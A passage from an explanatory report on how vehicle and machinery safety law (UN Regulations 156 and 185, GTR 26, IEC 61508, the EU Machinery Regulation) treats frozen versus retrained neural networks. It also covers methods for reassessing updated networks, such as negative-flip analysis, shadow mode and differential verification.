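Freezing makes the first step straightforward. Determinism helps with the fourth, because engineers can run both versions on the same recordings and know that every difference comes from the new weights. If the outputs differ on 2,000 frames out of ten million, they can look at all 2,000. They still have to decide which differences matter, and they cannot use the comparison to find a new error on a scene that nobody recorded.

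The maker carries out the fourth step itself, so much depends on its judgement. It also gives the software relevant to each approval an identification number, which inspectors can read from the car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, for example, has sections on identifying software and on modifying an approved vehicle type. Under Regulation No. 156, the number has to change if an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker concludes that retraining does not affect the approval, two cars can show the same number while running different weights, and only a hash of the weights would distinguish them.

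The regulation does not require makers to build updatable networks, and it does not cover a car that permits no updates. It would still cover a car with a hardwired detector and an updatable planner. The third step would matter just as much for that car, because a new planner could use the detector's unchanged output dangerously, much as an update caused Waymo's school-bus fault.

### The new rules for automated driving

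In June 2026, the forum adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members include countries, such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

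A safety management system is a company's procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that it must cover the driving system's full life cycle and that auditors must examine it. The maker tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must show that its simulations are credible. After deployment, the maker must keep monitoring and reporting the vehicles' performance, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

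A letter from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, describes the safety case required in the January 2026 draft. Makers had to bring together claims, arguments and evidence, and have someone independent review them. The vehicle had to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and countries could run their own tests to confirm the maker's results.

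Determinism would make a confirmatory test easier to compare with the original test, and freezing the network would make monitoring reports easier to combine, but neither shows that the car drives as well as a careful human.

The industry group objected that the draft did not explain how to measure such a driver, or how many "reasonably foreseeable" situations makers had to deal with. That uncertainty affects frozen and updatable networks alike. But a maker could hardly argue that a road worker in reflective clothing was unforeseeable, especially now that the IIHS has published its track tests.

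### Whether a car with a permanent network could comply

The main duties in the new framework do not seem to rule out a network that nobody can patch. A maker can audit its procedures, build a safety case and monitor its cars without being able to change the weights. But it would run into difficulty when monitoring reveals a fault.

In May 2026, the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance on what should happen after an "occurrence", the framework's term for a reportable safety event. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the maker would analyse every occurrence but have some freedom in how it responds. It would not always have to find something to correct, or carry out every correction it identified before closing the case. Its decision would depend on the consequences of the fault and the effect of making a change.

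Under that text, the maker of a hardwired detector could leave a minor weakness in place, but not the blind spot for road workers if it put them at unreasonable risk. The maker would then have to protect them by other means, such as an updatable second detector or slower driving wherever road crews might be. If nothing else worked, it would have to replace the chips or take the cars off the road. The legal case for a permanent network therefore depends heavily on what else in the car the maker can change.

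Changes in traffic law are another difficulty. The January draft required vehicles to comply with local traffic rules, and the industry group accepted that a maker's management system should help the maker collect and apply new rules. A lower speed limit is easy to add to a map, but a new type of road sign is harder to handle because a hardwired network may have no category for it. The maker could also map these signs, but the map would often lack temporary ones at roadworks.

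The Commission's list of possible amendments from October 2026 includes a further duty to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This duty would be demanding for permanent networks. If a maker had to replace the chip in 100,000 cars, and 500 workshops could each fit four a day, the work would take 50 working days, even with every chip ready and every owner coming when asked. In the meantime, the plan would have to rely on restricting or stopping the cars.

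Narrowing the ODD might itself need official attention. The industry group asked for a practical way to change an ODD after certification, without full recertification for small adjustments. This would especially help the maker of a hardwired network, because restricting where the car operates may be the maker's quickest remedy.

### When the rules take effect

The new Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object, according to the treaty notification from the United Nations (2026). The Secretary-General sent them the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The regulation will not bind countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it yet. UN News reported a different timetable, with the regulation entering into force in roughly a month.

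The GTR has no such waiting period, but it does not directly affect carmakers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of a GTR into its own law, and must notify the forum if it concludes that it cannot. The industry group argues that the US regulator has no legal power to approve a safety case before a car goes on sale.

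The EU and China have their own timetables for rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU's existing type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in March. Its recitals call for documents showing that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable risk "during the ADS lifetime". China told the UN working party that its national standard builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

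| Rules | Who must comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Makers seeking approval in countries that apply it | Not yet in force, expected around 30 January 2027 |
| GTR No. 26 | Nobody directly, until a country puts it into national law | Adopted in June 2026 |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Makers seeking EU type approval | In force, amended in March 2026 |
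| China's GB 44721:2026 | Makers of vehicles with Level 3 or 4 automation | Published; applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |

Level 3 systems drive the vehicle but may prompt a person to take over, while Level 4 systems can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help.

### Who should approve a retrained network

Governments and carmakers disagree about how often a new version should go back to the approval authority. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles mainly through an "AI management system". According to GlobalAutoRegs, this system would cover how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors its products. It would operate alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The proposal is meant to avoid AI-specific test procedures for each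 product and re-approval of model updates.

One argument for this approach is that it avoids delaying fixes. Waymo took eight weeks to find and correct its school-bus fault across its fleet. If an authority had then needed another eight weeks to approve the new version, the cars would have driven with the known fault for twice as long. An authority would also learn little by repeating a few track tests on a network whose dangerous errors are too rare to show up in them. Its experts might learn more by examining how the company chose its data and compared the old version with the new one.

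But an audit of a company's procedures gives only indirect evidence about a particular network. A maker could follow a sensible procedure when retraining its detector and still introduce a blind spot. An independent examiner of the new version might ask a question the maker had not considered, but the proposal would remove that examination. The FAA already faces a similar problem with aircraft systems that keep learning.

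The Dutch proposal conflicts less with the other UN documents than it appears to. The AI group's draft calls for reassessing each retrained version, which may not require a new approval. The 2024 guidance calls for recertification only if an update significantly changes a certified function. It is unclear who would decide whether a change is significant. Under Regulation No. 156 the manufacturer already makes the first assessment, and an AI management system could give the manufacturer more control over the final decision.

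The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, also warned in its comments on the GTR that extensive documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow the development of systems that makers want to update continuously. A maker might then keep an older network in its cars because getting a better one approved would cost too much, and not for any safety reason. The industry would benefit from lighter rules, but the incentive it describes is real whenever approval costs as much for a small correction as for a large change.

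Britain has suggested another way to avoid repeated assessments, which is to approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. One approved system could then go into several models of car, which would suit a fixed network because every model would use the same weights. The British paper lists difficulties, including how to divide the requirements between supplier and carmaker and who would be legally responsible. Engineers would still have to validate a detector in each vehicle, because one that works behind the windscreen of a low car may perform differently on a tall van.

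### Approving software for cars already on the road

Type approval traditionally applies to vehicles that a maker is about to produce and sell. Software updates create a problem because they change cars that have already been sold and registered. In November 2025, the UN forum revised R.E.3, its consolidated resolution on vehicle construction, to let makers apply for new approvals for software on registered vehicles.

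The Netherlands questioned whether this was compatible with the principles of type approval, the 1958 agreement and EU law, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It was concerned about traceability, having several approvals for one vehicle type, applying approval requirements to vehicles no longer in production, and product markings.

Suppose the car with the pedestrian detector leaves the factory in 2026 with version 1 of the network. By 2029, new cars of the same type have version 4, which needs a faster processor, while older cars have version 3. The two versions have the same type name but different approvals, and the marking on the older car may still refer to the approval for version 1. An inspector would need reliable records to tell which evidence applied to which car.

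A discussion paper proposes giving new vehicles "live" approvals under the normal procedure and vehicles in service "legacy" approvals, which authorities would update through a revised version of the existing process for amending an approval. This would require changes to the 1958 agreement's procedures and another revision of R.E.3. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate UN group was discussing how to add provisions on software identification and updates to several UN Regulations.

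A hardwired network would avoid most of this administration, because the network in the car would always be the one the authority approved. But the car would also keep that network if the authority later learned it was dangerous, even if a better version was ready for approval. The owner could get the new version only by having the chip replaced, which would raise further questions about approving a change to a registered vehicle.

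According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on automated driving has left several of these issues for its next phase, including how to treat system updates and what thresholds to apply to them. The first meeting of that phase is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its agenda also includes end-to-end driving systems, which Japan had raised in October. The group expects to amend the rules at least twice, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Carmakers designing a hardwired chip before then will have to choose its weights without knowing how the rules will treat a replacement.

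## What industrial safety standards and machinery law ask of a fixed or changed network

Presses, forklifts and other machines come under different standards and laws from cars. The main standard is IEC 61508, and from January 2027 the main law in the EU will be the new Machinery Regulation. Suppose a camera films the opening of a metal press, and a small frozen network labels each image "hand" or "no hand". The control system stops the press when the label is "hand". The training images included very few thick blue gloves, so the network misses any hand in a blue glove.

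### How IEC 61508 treats the press camera

Under IEC 61508, stopping the press is a safety function, which means that it keeps the machine in a safe state or returns it to one. Engineers assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much risk it has to remove. If a hand enters the closing press once every eight hours, and the network misses the one hand in 10,000 that is in a blue glove, it misses 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ hands per hour. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, that rate is slightly too high even for SIL 1, the lowest level. For SIL 3, the network could miss no more than one hand in 1.25 million.

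The level also affects how engineers develop the software. Tables in the standard's 2010 edition grade each technique at each level, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" are both "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Developers who want to use either at those levels must justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement.

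The first entry concerns using AI to predict and correct faults while a system runs. The second concerns systems that rearrange themselves after a fault, for example by moving a task to another processor. These entries don't ban neural networks in general, and a frozen hand detector falls outside both. A network that kept changing its own weights would be harder to reconcile with the tables.

Freezing removes that objection, but IEC 61508 gives engineers no method for showing that a trained network recognises hands. ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that mature functional-safety standards did not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. An IEC committee has spent several years on a third edition of IEC 61508.

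The standard also requires engineers to analyse the effects of a software change before making it, and then to repeat the development and testing stages it affects. If they correct one line of ordinary code, they may be able to show that the rest of the program still works as before. They can rarely show this for any part of a retrained network, because retraining can change every weight.

### Sorting AI by its role and by the methods available

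ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on functional safety and AI, classifies each use of AI in two ways. The first is usage level, which describes the AI's role in a safety function. The examples in the table do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The network that stops the press |
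| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that diagnoses wear in the press's brake |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A language model that writes the code for stopping the press |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision possible | A model that suggests test images for engineers to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that changes how often the safety system has to act |
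| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A chatbot on a separate computer |

The second way is by class, which describes how far existing methods can show that the AI is safe. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods, such as extra testing, that would reduce the risk enough. Class III covers AI for which nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough.

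A network is easier to fit into existing standards if a scientific theory already explains how its outputs should depend on its inputs. ISO/IEC notes that a model can then be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets functional-safety requirements. The network that estimates a motor's angle from currents and voltages may come close to meeting this condition. No comparable theory explains how to recognize a hand from pixel values, so the press camera probably belongs at level A1 in Class II. Its engineers would need evidence about the training images, tests with many kinds of glove and lighting, and perhaps a second sensor.

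A large generative model that decided by itself when to stop the press would also be at level A1, but probably in Class III. Even if it were frozen and deterministic, engineers would not know what its pretraining covered or how to test enough of its possible inputs.

A maker can reduce what it has to prove about a model by giving the model a less critical role, but freezing the weights does not change that role. The forklift's voice model, for example, probably belongs at level C, because its mistakes affect how often the laser scanner and the stop button are needed.

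ISO/IEC also warns that as developers repeatedly retrain a model with more examples of common situations, it may improve on those and get worse at rare but critical ones. If the maker of the press camera collected images from its customers' factories, nearly all might show bare hands, so retraining on them might not help with hands in blue gloves.

### The specifications that will follow the report

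TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Three technical specifications, numbered TS 22440, are due to follow it, covering requirements (part 1), guidance (part 2) and examples (part 3). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so it still had to go through further stages before publication.

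According to BSI, the series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design, develop and verify safety functions. For the last of these, TR 5469 covers only design and development, so verification is new. The examples also take account of how security threats can affect safety.

An ISO/IEC committee on AI prepared the 2024 report. A joint working group with members from that committee and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing the new series. Having both committees involved should make the series easier to use alongside IEC 61508. A requirements document would also give assessors something to check a frozen network against. At present, assessors and the maker have to agree on the methods case by case.

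### When EU law requires an outside assessor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines and their safety components. It does not cover cars. Makers may check most machines against the requirements themselves. For six categories in Part A of Annex I, they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The body can examine a sample of the product, assess the maker's whole quality system or check each unit.

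Four of the six categories are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts. The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), describes the other two as safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with embedded systems of the same kind. If a company sells the hand-detecting camera separately, the safety component category could apply. If the press maker builds it in, the machine category could apply, and the notified body would assess only the camera system.

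Both categories cover only systems that ensure safety functions. The press camera ensures one because its purpose is to protect people. The forklift's voice model carries out the driver's commands while the scanner provides the protection, so the model would fall outside both categories even if it kept learning.

### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The press camera's network changed during training but does not change in use, so whether it counts as self-evolving depends on whether the term covers training or only changes in use.

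Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, argues that frozen networks are included. It says regulators are concerned about hard-to-predict behaviour that emerges from learning, and that a network keeps this behaviour after training ends. Its list of affected systems includes pre-trained classifiers and even models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and then "frozen". It cites no court decision or official guidance for this reading.

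The lawyers Launer and Karrasch (2026) take the opposite view in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, where they told machine makers that the rule does not cover a system that is fully trained and no longer develops. *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a presentation by the Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, gives the same reading, based on recital 55 in the regulation's introduction.

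Gorenflos López (2025) reproduces that recital in German in *Regulierte Intelligenz*. The recital limits mandatory outside assessment of safety software to self-evolving systems. It excludes software that cannot learn or develop further and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The frozen hand detector meets the first condition, but it is less clear that it meets the second, because engineers trained the network to recognise hands and did not program it to. Gorenflos López, who works for the German machinery association VDMA, points out that many systems could fall between self-evolving systems and the excluded software.

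The wording favours the narrower reading, in which "self-evolving" refers to changes in use. If training alone made a system self-evolving, the term would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Other parts of the regulation also suggest the narrower reading. According to Launer and Karrasch, a maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards arising from the machine's self-evolving behaviour during its life. Such a system must also not shift the limits of its safety functions. Neither rule would have much purpose for a network whose behaviour is fixed.

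The reasons for outside assessment support Intertek's reading. The regulation allows the European Commission to put a seriously risky category in Part A if there are no suitable standards for it or the methods for assessing the risk are uncertain. Both can be true of a frozen network. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), a German article written while the EU was drafting the regulation, warned against relying on machine learning to keep people away from moving parts. It said that designers of neural networks often could not explain a system's behaviour satisfactorily even afterwards, a problem that freezing the network does not solve.

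Some designs are harder to classify. A camera might have frozen weights but automatically adjust its detection threshold to the light in the factory, or its last layer might remain adjustable. The words "fully or partially" could bring such a system into Part A even under the narrower reading. A completely hardwired network with a fixed threshold would be the clearest case for exclusion from Part A, although it would still be included under Intertek's reasoning.

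### What happens until someone settles the question

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but guidance on AI in safety functions has been difficult to write. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) refers to a "wide variety of positions" on the subject, so the leader of the subgroup wrote a basic proposal for the other experts to comment on.

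By November, the experts had approved four chapters, on subjects such as vibration and cybersecurity. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the text on AI. The complete guide is due by the end of 2026, but it will not be binding, and only the courts can settle what the regulation means.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so makers may have to choose a reading before the guide appears. Following Intertek means paying for an assessment that may be unnecessary. Makers can avoid that cost by following the lawyers, but if a court later disagrees, they will have sold machines without a mandatory assessment.

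The press camera's maker may need a notified body whether or not the network is self-evolving. Part B of the same annex includes protective devices that detect people, and makers of Part B products can assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to meet the law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the regulation. Freezing would make a clearer difference for a safety component that neither part of the annex would otherwise cover.

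Makers with certificates under the old Machinery Directive can keep using them until they expire. But if the new AI or cybersecurity requirements apply to a product, its maker must show that the product meets those too. The European Commission's draft minutes from April, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), explain that a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

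### What the Digital Omnibus changes

Until this year, a machine with AI in a safety function was due to come under the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

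KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators introduced this change at short notice and that it remained contentious for a long time. KAN is a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation.

The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, training data, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. Most of these would take as much work for a frozen network as for one that learns. For example, the maker of the press camera would have to check whether the training images included enough gloves, and monitor the camera in factories after selling it. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those written for the AI Act.

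The Omnibus does not define "self-evolving", but it makes the definition more important. Under the AI Act, AI in a product like the press counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The new requirements will cover only AI that is high-risk in this sense. If a frozen network is not self-evolving, and no other rule requires third-party assessment, its maker could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

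That would give frozen networks a large legal advantage, which would be easier to justify for a network that estimates a well-understood physical quantity than for a hand detector that misses gloved hands.

### When a change becomes a substantial modification

The Machinery Regulation treats some changes made after a machine goes on sale as "substantial modifications". Whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the machine, or for the affected part of a larger installation, and must repeat the conformity assessment. People who modify their own machines for non-professional use are exempt.

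A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it physically or digitally after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

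Retraining is a digital change, so it can meet the first condition. The second condition gives the maker a good reason to plan updates before selling the machine. If the maker's documents describe how it will retrain, test and install new versions, an update that follows them is not a substantial modification, even if it changes every weight. The fourth condition was clearly written for physical machinery and is hard to apply to a network.

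The rule is stricter for distributors and importers, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, whether or not it then needs more protection. A distributor that retrained the press camera for a customer would probably take on those duties.

### The press camera before and after retraining

Suppose the camera's maker learns about the blue gloves and retrains the network on 2,000 pictures of them. Version 2 detects every gloved hand in the tests, but it misses bare hands holding a shiny piece of metal, hands that version 1 detected. If one hand in 1,000 holds such a piece, version 2 has a miss rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the rate for version 1.

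Version 2 is also larger and takes 30 milliseconds longer to process an image. Engineers commonly assume that a hand moves at two metres a second, so the hand could travel another six centimetres before the press begins to stop. The camera would therefore have to detect hands six centimetres further from the press, even if version 2 made no mistakes.

The legal position depends on who changes the network and how. The narrow reading in the table is Launer and Karrasch's, and the broad reading is Intertek's.

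| Situation | Self-evolving, narrow reading | Self-evolving, broad reading | Substantial modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker sells the press with version 1 frozen | No | Yes | No change has taken place |
| The maker installs version 2 under its update plan | No | Yes | No, because the maker planned it |
| The factory retrains the network without the maker | No | Yes | Only if the new risk makes further protection necessary |
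| The maker designs the camera to keep learning in the factory | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because the maker planned it |

In the second case, the maker must still ensure that the camera meets the safety requirements. If a notified body has certified version 1, the maker must tell that body about any change that might affect compliance, and get its approval before selling presses with version 2. The maker therefore still has to find the fault with shiny metal, even with an update plan.

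The definition fits neural networks poorly, as the third case shows. Suppose the factory produces version 2 itself, and its safety engineer then discovers that it misses some hands. If the factory keeps version 2 and adds a light curtain that stops the press, it has to connect the curtain to the safety control system. The retraining then fits the definition, and the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the factory reinstalls version 1 instead, it needs no new protective device, so the retraining was arguably never a substantial modification. If nobody discovers the fault, the factory won't know that the press needs more protection.

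The guide may eventually explain how to apply the definition to software. As of April 2026, the experts working on substantial modification had held two meetings and reported slow progress.

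## How a changed network is assessed again, and designs that reduce the need

After a network is changed, the maker of a car or a press needs to know how much of its old evidence still holds, whatever the law requires. Retraining can change any output, and methods for narrowing down what has changed only partly succeed. Some designs therefore put the correction somewhere easier to check than the network's weights.

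### Why a correction spreads

A detector with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it gives each object a score:

score = 2 × outline + 0 × stripes

Here "outline" measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the object's shape resembles a person's, and "stripes" is 1 if the object has bright stripes. The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above 1. Dark clothes hide much of the road worker's outline, so she scores 0.8 and the detector misses her. Retraining on pictures of her raises the weight for stripes from 0 to 0.5.

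| Object | Outline | Stripes | Original | After retraining | After raising the threshold to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road worker | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8, missed | 1.3, detected | 1.3, detected |
| Striped barrier | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6, ignored | 1.1, mistaken for a person | 1.1, ignored |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van | 0.55 | 0 | 1.1, detected | 1.1, detected | 1.1, missed |

The detector now finds the road worker but also reports the barrier as a person. Raising the threshold removes the false detection, but the detector then misses the half-hidden pedestrian, who has no stripes. A programmer could have written a separate rule for road workers, but training can only adjust weights that every object shares, and a real network has millions of these weights.

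The work after such a correction is also slower than for ordinary code. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) points out that a carmaker may have to collect new data, retrain the network and verify it again. One theme in its interviews with people in the industry was that the burden of verification leads people to take shortcuts.

### Regressions behind a better average

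Suppose engineers run an old and a new network on the same 100,000 test cases. The old network makes 1,000 errors and the new one makes 800, but 500 of those 800 are on cases the old network got right.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 98,500 | 500 |
| Old network wrong | 700 | 300 |

The total has fallen by 20 percent, but 500 of the 800 errors the new network makes are new. Researchers call these negative flips. Whether the update makes the car safer depends on how dangerous the new errors are compared with the corrected ones. If 10 of the 700 corrected errors could have caused a collision, and 30 of the 500 new ones could, the number of errors that could cause a collision rises by 20 even though the total falls.

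Image classifiers show the same pattern. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues trained a network on half the categories in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, then replaced it with a larger network trained on all the categories (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, 2025). The error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent. But the new network misclassified some images that the old one had classified correctly, amounting to 6.14 percent of all images in those categories. This implies that it corrected the old network's errors on about 9.4 percent.

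Updates to language models can cause negative flips too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give the example of a model that correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor answered the howler monkey. They looked for a signal, such as low confidence, that would reveal a negative flip when the right answer isn't known. Some signals helped on some tasks, but none worked best for every update, and combining them rarely did better than using the best single one.

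### Deciding what to check again

Change-impact analysis traces a change through the safety case to find the claims it affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that marks each part of the argument for reuse, rechecking or revision. For a pedestrian detector retrained without changing its architecture, the result might look like this:

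| Claim | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software passes images on without corrupting them | Reuse | This software has not changed |
| The processor responds in time | Recheck | The amount of arithmetic is the same, but the compiler may arrange it differently |
| The car detects memory faults | Recheck | The stored hash and checksums must match the new weights |
| The training images cover the people on these streets | Revise | The set contains new pictures |
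| The network detects pedestrians reliably | Revise | Any output may have changed |

The analysis saves work on the software and hardware around the network, but hardly any on the last claim, which usually needs the most evidence.

For that claim, engineers use a regression suite, a stored set of tests that every new version must pass. The suite should include every failure found so far. Engineers should compare the versions case by case, because comparing totals would hide the 500 new errors. The suite misses errors on scenes it doesn't contain. It also loses value if developers keep retraining until the network passes, because they are then fitting the network to the test.

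A test suite needs a fixed standard as well as fixed cases. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a release procedure for medical models that compares each version with an absolute minimum and with a permanent reference. The researchers tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, which is not a neural network but raises the same question. The first version detected 72.3 percent of cases. After they added data from another hospital, a later version detected 70.2 percent. That was above the 66 percent minimum but below the reference by more than the allowed 1.5 points, so the procedure sent the model for human review. If it had compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could each have lost 1.4 points without triggering a review, for a total loss of 14 points.

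### Training that protects old answers

Developers can also discourage negative flips during training. Ricci and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one, especially on images that the old one had classified correctly. They also added a bonus to the new categories' scores during training, so the network had to learn a wider margin to rank an old category above a new one. That margin remained when they removed the bonus after training.

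In the ImageNet test, two versions of this method cut negative flips from 6.14 percent to 3.79 and 3.49 percent, and both had a lower overall error rate than ordinary retraining. Even the better result leaves about 870 new errors among the 25,000 test images in the original categories. The method therefore makes a changed network less likely to fail reassessment, but the network still has to be reassessed.

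Developers could try to allow no negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that starts with this strict limit, then relaxes it into a penalty that training can handle. Even a network that met the strict limit would have met it only on the examples its developers checked.

### Running the new version unseen

A maker can install the new network beside the old one and let it process the same camera images without controlling the car. Engineers often call this shadow mode. The car records the scenes on which the two networks disagree, and people decide which network was right. If the networks give yes-or-no answers, people would need to review only 1,200 of the 100,000 cases in the example.

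Shadow mode also collects evidence without exposing the public to the new network's mistakes. A million cars driven for an hour a day would gather 30 million hours in a month, the amount SIL 3 would require if no dangerous failure occurred. But the cars would record nothing in the 300 cases where both networks are wrong. If neither network detects people in reflective clothing, for example, shadow mode will not reveal it. Those failures would have to be found another way to be counted.

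The method suits a detector better than a planner. People can compare a detector's output with what was in the road, but if a new planner would have steered differently, they can't be sure how other drivers would have reacted, just as in a replayed incident. The car's computer also needs enough spare capacity to run both networks.

### Reusing proofs

A formal proof about the old weights no longer applies after retraining, but a verifier may be able to reuse some of the work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lists several methods for doing this. One of them, IVAN, starts by splitting the problem into the same cases that worked for a related network. The verifier still has to check the cases for the new weights, but it spends less time finding a useful split.

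Other methods store part of a proof as a template. Suppose a verifier has shown that any values within certain bounds at layer 2 lead to a safe output. If all the possible values at layer 2 in a later proof fall within those bounds, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network where half the proofs match a template, this saves at most 0.5 × 5/7, or 36 percent, of the work, not counting the work of making and checking templates.

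Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the benefit of templates varies widely and that they can slow verification down. Their tool chooses where to use templates and skips them if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method of reuse. The tests involved many verification questions about one unchanged network, so they do not show how much time a maker would save after retraining. The template above depends only on the layers after layer 2, so it would still be valid if the first two layers changed, but a change to any later layer would require a new proof.

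### Proving that two versions agree

A maker that trusts the old network may want to prove that the new one behaves the same way. This can mean proving that their numerical outputs differ by less than a set amount, or that both assign the same label.

Tracking the difference between the old and new networks directly can give a tighter bound on how far their outputs differ. Suppose the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.01x, with x between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds each output separately gets ranges of −2 to 2 and −2.01 to 2.01, which show only that the outputs differ by at most 4.01. A verifier that tracks the difference, 0.01x, shows that they differ by at most 0.01.

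In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues applied this idea to networks that classify particle collisions at CERN. Developers had pruned the new versions, removing some of the weights to make them smaller. The median speedup over α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the later competitions, was more than 300-fold. But tracking differences did not help prove that two networks always choose the same label, and Teuber and colleagues showed that this is a basic limitation of the approach.

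Such proofs are most useful when a maker compresses a network or rounds its weights and wants nothing else to change. If the maker retrains the detector to find the road worker, the two versions must give different outputs for pictures of her. Engineers would want to prove that the outputs match for all other pictures, but they have no formula that separates pictures of her from the rest. If the outputs did match, the new network would also keep any other mistakes the old one made.

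### Approving changes in advance

The US medical regulator, the FDA, already approves some changes to devices before the maker carries them out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Significant changes generally need another submission, but a maker can avoid this for changes that the agency has already reviewed in a predetermined change control plan.

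The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA expects the maker to set the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails them, the maker can't release it under the plan and will probably need a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

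*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps doctors recognise a lung disease. Version 1 used only the patient's scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also considers age, sex and lung capacity, and it uses version 1 if these details are missing.

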